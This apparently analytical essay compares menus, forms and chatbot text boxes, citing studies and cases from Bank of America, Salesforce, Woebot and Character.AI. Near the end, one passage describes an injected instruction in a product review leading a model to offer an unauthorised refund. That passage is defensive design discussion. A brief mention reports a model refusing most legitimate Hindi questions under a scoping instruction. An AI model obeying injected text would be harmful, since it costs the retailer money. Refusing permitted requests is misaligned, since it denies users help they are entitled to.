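The bank does use generative models in tools for its staff. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the bank had built Erica's platform to work with later AI models. In July, Bank of America (2026) announced it had added generative AI to EricaAssist, which more than 18,000 employees use to serve clients. The bank says the new features provide guidance in under three seconds and that EricaAssist shortens the average call by nearly a minute. An employee can notice a bad suggestion before the client hears it, but might miss it when trying to keep calls short.

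### How often does a support bot need a person?

Bank of America says that more than 98% of Erica's users "find the information they need", but doesn't explain how it measured this. Forrester's *A Peek At Bank Of America’s AI Playbook* calls the 98% a containment rate, which normally means the share of conversations that end without a human taking over. These are different measures, and neither is the share of requests that Erica matched to the right intent.

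Suppose 1,000 customers use a bot and 650 get the right answer. Of the other 350, 200 reach a person and 150 give up. The containment rate is 80%, because 800 customers never reached a person, but only 65% got the right answer. The rate can also make a bot look worse than it is. If someone reports a disputed payment and the bot correctly sends them to the disputes team, the transfer lowers the containment rate.

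The bank's business customers use a related assistant, CashPro Chat, on a platform where companies approve payments, send wires and manage accounts. Abbey Novack, who runs service products for CashPro, told American Banker that the assistant's containment rate was about 43%, so about 57% of inquiries went to a live person. In August 2025 the bank said Erica handled more than 40% of client interactions on the platform, which is consistent with Novack's figure.

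The 98% counts users and the 43% counts inquiries, so the figures don't show that the consumer version works more than twice as well. A person who usually finds the right information might count as a success in the 98% despite several failed requests. Business customers may also ask harder questions, and Novack said that many don't know where to find things on a platform with so many functions. Still, the bank expects to raise the 43% by expanding the information CashPro Chat covers, which suggests that gaps in coverage cause some of the handovers.

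Different groups of the bank's staff need lists of very different lengths. Erica for Employees has about 614 workflows, mostly for the technology help desk. American Banker reports that calls to the desk fell by 55%, while the bank's own statement gives 50%. Ask Merrill, for wealth management staff, has about 10,000 answers and an annual review to keep them current. Calls to the contact centre that supports its users fell by about 38% over six years. The bank attributes the help-desk decline to Erica, but other things also changed in those years, including the end of the pandemic, during which many employees had needed help working from home.

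Even Ask Merrill's long list doesn't always give people what they want. It covers the procedure for a dead client's account, but as a six-page presentation in which staff have to find the relevant part themselves. The bank is testing a generative model that would answer the specific question, with a person reviewing and approving the content.

A bot can also fail to recognise a request that its list covers. In Zaera and colleagues' tests, the system chose the right intent for about 76% of the in-scope requests in the mattress shop's messages. If a shop's list covered 80% of what customers wanted and the bot recognised 76% of that, only about 61% of customers would get the right item. Recognition tends to get worse as a list grows, so the longest list isn't necessarily the best.

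### Why did Salesforce add fixed steps?

Salesforce's Agentforce initially gave its language model much more freedom. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the model made every decision as it went along, from interpreting the request to choosing the action, and the same input could lead to different results. Salesforce accepts this for many conversations, but not for loan approvals or patient triage, where a company needs to repeat and audit the steps.

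In October 2025, Salesforce (2025) introduced Agent Script, a language in which developers write the steps an agent must follow and leave other decisions to the model. One reason it gave was "brittle reasoning chains that fail in production". In a separate explanation, Salesforce warns that agents can drift from their task, which could lead to bad service and lost customers.

The blog Cygnus Alpha gives a second-hand account of a failure at Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers. Vivint had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every customer interaction, but the agent sometimes didn't. Ordinary code can fix this by sending the survey whenever a conversation closes, without interpreting anything the customer wrote.

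In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives had lost some trust in language models over the previous year. Some commentators called this a retreat, but *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* disputes that. Salesforce Ben, a site that covers the company's products, quotes Salesforce's reply that "the LLM alone is not sufficient". The reply seems fair, because Agent Script still uses a model. Customers can make the same requests as before, and Agent Script's fixed steps limit what happens next, so the change needn't lower coverage.

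Salesforce Ben also cites chief executive Marc Benioff's claim that the company's agents were about 93% accurate. The figure is hard to use without a definition of "accurate". If it applied to each step of a process, and errors were independent, all five steps of a five-step process would be correct only about 70% of the time. That would be a good reason to replace some of the agent's steps with fixed ones. But Salesforce sells both the fixed steps and the agents, and neither its explanation nor the Vivint story compares the same agent's errors before and after the change.

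### Woebot's approved replies

Woebot, a mental health chatbot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Harvard's *Woebot*, every message it sent came from a bank of statements and questions that conversational designers and mental health experts had approved. In that design, coverage also depends on whether the bank has a suitable reply to what someone has just said.

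HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April 2025 that Woebot Health would retire its app on 30 June. Founder Alison Darcy told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements caused the shutdown. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) adds her view that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it. Given her explanation, the shutdown is not proof that people prefer chatbots that can say anything.

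The company therefore still faced the expense of regulation, even with approved replies. Darcy's account is one founder's explanation, and it leaves open how many users found the replies too limited. The company had announced in July 2023 that it would study the safety and effectiveness of adding large language models, so it was at least interested in using more than scripted replies. A fair test would have given similar users either the approved replies or a language model over the same period and compared how they fared.

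### When the missing requests are missing on purpose

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, whereas games and role play make up only 0.4% of messages on ChatGPT. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that it first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms the November date and lists videos, stories and streams among the features teenagers could still use.

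The company then offered Stories, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as a visual experience in which users choose how the characters and plot develop. Choosing from a menu lets someone find out what happens in a haunted house, but it doesn't let them tell a favourite character about a bad day at school.

Whether that second request counts as lost coverage depends on the domain. If the domain is everything teenagers want from the service, coverage fell sharply. If it is only what the company now considers suitable for them, the request is out of scope and is left out of the calculation. A company can raise its coverage by narrowing the domain, so it should also publish how many former requests it has excluded.

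Teenagers' reactions to the ban on open-ended chat were mixed. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes one on Reddit who was angry about the ban but also happy, because "my addiction might be over finally". Another was disappointed but thought the ban was right. The article describes Stories as less psychologically dubious than the chatbots, which could send users unprompted messages, but says it is not yet clear how teenagers will use the format.

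YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that safety advocates weren't convinced by Stories, and YPulse accuses the company in the headline of trying to bring the chats back. A format designed to keep teenagers on the site could still take up a lot of their time, even if they can only choose from a menu.

A few Reddit comments can't show how many teenagers moved to Stories, gave up the service or went to another chatbot. To find out, researchers would need usage figures from before and after the ban and a way to follow those who left. Even then, the ban, the daily time limit and the new format came within weeks of each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate their effects.

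## Do people do better with menus and forms or with a text box?

A menu can't handle a request it doesn't include. But the furniture retailer's form and chatbot can both handle the return of a cracked table, so researchers can compare the two kinds of interface directly on tasks like this. In most of the experiments, people preferred clicking to typing. When people type, they also leave out details that the model needs, a problem that satisfaction ratings can miss.

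### The vocabulary problem

Many early computer systems required people to type the exact word a programmer had chosen. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five application areas. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20%.

A programmer who named a command after their own favourite word would therefore lose most users on the first try. Picking a more popular word helps only up to a point. If a share pᵢ of people favour word i, the chance that two people agree is

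p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

When this sum is below 0.20, the square of the largest share is too, so the largest share is below √0.20, or about 45%. More than half of the users would therefore choose a word other than the most popular one.

Furnas and colleagues proposed that systems accept many words for the same thing. In a passage that Durusau quotes on his blog, they report that rich lists of alternatives can raise success rates three- to fivefold. Dialogflow's synonym lists use the same idea.

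Systems that accepted whole sentences had a related problem, which researchers call habitability. A restricted language is habitable if people can say what they need within its limits. Ballim and Pallotta, in *Semantic Filtering by inference on domain knowledge in spoken language dialogue systems*, describe a prototype from the late 1990s for searching the Swiss phone book by voice. They point out that users may not know which words such a system can handle or which kinds of question it can answer.

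In the 1980s, engineers at Texas Instruments avoided both problems with NLMenu, which let people build a database question by choosing one phrase after another from menus. The program offered only phrases that could come next, so people could compose only questions it could process. Constrained decoding similarly permits only tokens that fit the schema.

Language models have largely solved the vocabulary problem for typed requests. A model can match "settee", "couch" and "that three-seater thing" to the same sofa without a list of synonyms. But customers still can't tell from an empty text box whether the chatbot can change a delivery date, whereas a menu would list that option if it were available.

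Menus have their own vocabulary problem, because people have to recognise the label that fits their case. A customer whose new chest of drawers has a sticking drawer must work out whether the retailer would call that "arrived damaged" or "faulty after use".

### Clicking against typing

In an online experiment in October 2022, researchers gave 416 people in Germany the same tasks to complete with a clothing shop's chatbot, such as checking a gift card balance, locating a parcel and finding the cost of a return. They randomly assigned each person to a version that worked mainly by buttons or mainly by typing. Those who typed found the chatbot less warm and less competent, and they were less satisfied and less willing to use it again. The researchers had expected people to prefer typing because it is more like talking to a person.

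On a seven-point scale, people rated ease of use at 5.4 on average with buttons and 4.7 with typing. They reported an average of 1.9 errors with buttons and 3.3 with typing. Both versions included two planted errors, where the chatbot asked people to rephrase whatever they had entered, so people seem to have encountered few other errors with buttons. When the researchers adjusted for ease of use, most of the differences in ratings were no longer statistically significant, though people who typed were still less satisfied.

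The set-up favoured buttons because participants had a list of tasks in front of them and the buttons matched those tasks well. The typing version used BERT to interpret messages. A current language model would misinterpret fewer of them, which would probably narrow the gap in errors, but people would still have to think of a question and type it.

Haugeland, Følstad and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the user experience of customer service chatbots*, also found signs of an advantage for buttons. The 35 people in their randomised experiment found the chatbot more practical and more pleasant to use with buttons than by typing. Typing didn't make the chatbot seem more human, reportedly because its replies weren't flexible enough.

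Comparisons of chatbots with ordinary menus and web pages mostly favour the menus and pages. Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres (2022), in *User interactions with chatbot interfaces vs. Menu-based interfaces*, found that people felt less in control with a chatbot than with a menu system and had to make more mental effort, which left them less satisfied. Fergencs, in *Engagement and Usability of Conversational Search*, found that a medical resource centre's chatbot was less usable than a search page on a website and no more engaging.

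In a 2022 experiment with 240 people, a conversational interface for housing recommendations earned more trust and satisfaction than a conventional web interface. Conversational interfaces can use buttons, so people who like them don't necessarily like typing.

The effort of typing can itself be useful. In *Natural Language Communication with a Conversational Teachable Agent* (Love, Law and colleagues, 2022), 46 adults taught a virtual pupil about rocks and minerals, either by clicking on sentences in an article or by typing the facts in their own words. Typing led to better learning, and those who did more rewording learned more.

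The learners benefited from typing even though the program matched each sentence to one of a fixed list of 30 rock features. A customer returning a table has no such reason to want the extra work of typing.

### What do people leave out?

Satisfaction ratings don't show whether people told the system enough. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

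When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Compared with those users, the group without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the group without an assigned model.

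GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, a drop of 29 percentage points. At least another 31 points were lost because participants' answers left out relevant conditions the model had mentioned.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Someone with a severe headache may not know that it matters how suddenly the pain began. Doctors ask questions partly because patients can't be expected to know which details matter.

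Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. They may also know more medicine, but a lack of medical knowledge explains little of the gap in naming conditions, because the tested models did so well when given the full scenario.

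### What if the details arrive one at a time?

People can add missing details later in a conversation, but models may use them badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

One instruction is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and may then fail to correct it.

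Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the way the researchers split and reworded the instructions explains little of the loss. The table shows selected results for the task closest to the retailer's, in which a model turns a request into calls to software functions.

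| Model (% correct) | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |

Laban and Hayashi found that models answer too early, guess the missing details and rely too much on their own earlier answers. Results also varied widely between runs of the same instruction, with an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to cause the problem.

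Repeating the details at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% with all the details in one message and 59.1% with one detail per message. A final message that restated everything raised the 59.1% to 76.6%. The model's earlier guesses were still in the prompt, which may be why it didn't recover fully.

A form avoids this problem because the model receives every field at once and has made no earlier guesses. A chatbot could get much the same result by collecting the details in conversation, then starting a new prompt with only those details.

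The main weakness of this evidence is that all the users were simulated. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated users always eventually gave enough information to solve the task. But Bean and colleagues give a reason to distrust simulated users in general. When they replaced their participants with models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores showed no relationship to real people's scores on the same scenarios. Current models may also cope better than those in the table.

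### Can structured questions repair the loss?

One remedy is for the system to ask for the information it needs. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a health assistant that asks about a person's circumstances before it answers. Its four studies included 163 people in total. Participants valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. In a randomised, blinded comparison, they rated the assistant as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than a baseline assistant.

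Those ratings don't show whether people reached the right conclusion. The assistant asked its questions in a chat, so the answers arrived over several messages, as in Laban and Hayashi's experiments. Asking questions could get more information from people while making that information harder for the model to use.

Forms may be better than chatbots at getting people to write something useful. *Taking the Chat out of Chatbot?* (Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis) compared web forms and chatbots for collecting online reviews. People wrote shorter, lower-quality reviews with the chatbots, though they may have found the chatbots more efficient. A structured template improved the reviews people wrote in forms, but adding structure to the chatbot didn't make people more satisfied or more willing to use it. Reviews contain free text either way, so a form can help people write more even when its fields are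 open.

A form for headaches could have everyone report how quickly the pain began, whether they have a fever and whether their neck is stiff. It would collect those details even from people who don't know they matter. However, it could prevent only the first part of the loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment, where the model hadn't received enough information to name a relevant condition.

The second part of the loss depends on what the system returns. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants did little better at choosing among them, with 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers correct. A fixed output could remove that choice by showing a single recommended action. But when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases, so many people would still get the wrong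 recommendation.

To measure how much a form helps, researchers could give the same model and medical scenarios to three groups, one with a text box, one with a chat that asks questions and one with a form. They would then need to check people's final answers against the doctors', as Bean and colleagues did.

### Adding controls to a text box

Developers can also combine typing with buttons and other controls. For *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants*, Li, Appleby and Suh (2024) surveyed and interviewed 20 professionals about using language models with knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. Participants, even the experts on language models, wanted a chat window with ready-made prompts they could edit. They also wanted to click on part of a chart and have the system fill in part of a prompt about it. The interviews recorded what people thought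 they would like, so they don't show whether such controls improve their work.

DirectGPT, a research prototype from 2024, added controls of this kind to ChatGPT. Users can select part of a text or drawing and apply a command to it instead of describing that part in words. *Mixed Modality Interaction in Conversational Recommender Systems* covers a wider range of controls for recommendation systems and reports a study of people's preferences that used video prototypes.

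A model can write the form while the customer waits. If a customer types, "The drawers keep sticking," the model could respond with three questions, with buttons for the answers: which drawer sticks, when the problem started and whether the chest stands level. This helps the customer know what to mention without adding those questions to everyone else's form.

However, the retailer no longer has a fixed domain that staff can review in advance, because the next customer may get a different form. The set of possible submissions depends on everything the model might write. The membership check is still exact for each form if the server saves the options offered.

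The server's check also protects the retailer less when the model chooses the options on the form. If the model reads a product review containing an injected instruction, it could offer "full refund, keep the item", and the server would accept that choice because it was on the form. The retailer would need a separate limit on refunds.

A safer version would let the model choose only from questions that staff have written. With a library of 200 questions, a form of one to three different questions could take

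200 + (200 × 199) + (200 × 199 × 198) = 7,920,400

forms, counting different orders separately. Staff couldn't review every form, but they could review all 200 questions and their options. The domain would be fixed again, and if the model chose badly, the customer would get an irrelevant question instead of an invented offer.

### Who is worse off with each design?

A design that does well on average in an experiment can still work badly for some people. Participants in the German experiment came from an online panel and had an average age of 30, so their preference for buttons may not hold for older people or those who rarely use a computer.

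Forms work worst for people with unusual cases, like the customer with the narrow staircase. A text box is riskier for people who don't know which details matter, such as a customer who doesn't think to mention that the missing part is the wall strap.

Both menus and text boxes can be hard to use for people who have difficulty reading and writing. Buttons spare them from spelling and composing a sentence, and in a 2022 experiment on voting-advice applications, less educated participants found buttons easier to use than text fields. But a menu with 400 products requires a lot of reading. With a text box, a language model can interpret misspelled messages, and people who can dictate don't have to type, although they may still struggle to read a long reply.

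Which interface is easier also depends on a person's disability. Someone whose tremor slows their typing may find five large buttons much easier than a text box. A blind customer who uses a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, may prefer to dictate a sentence rather than listen to a long list of options. The screen reader may also be unable to describe buttons that the developer hasn't labelled properly.

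The retailer's form offers only English, French and Spanish, but staff can check every translation. A Polish speaker could write to the chatbot in Polish, though its scope check may work worse than in English. In OffTopicEval, for example, an instruction meant to keep one model on topic made it refuse most legitimate questions in Hindi.

The retailer therefore needs results for each group as well as an overall success rate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 customers complete the form correctly, but 30 of the 40 who use a screen reader fail. The form then works for 95% of all customers but only 25% of screen-reader users.
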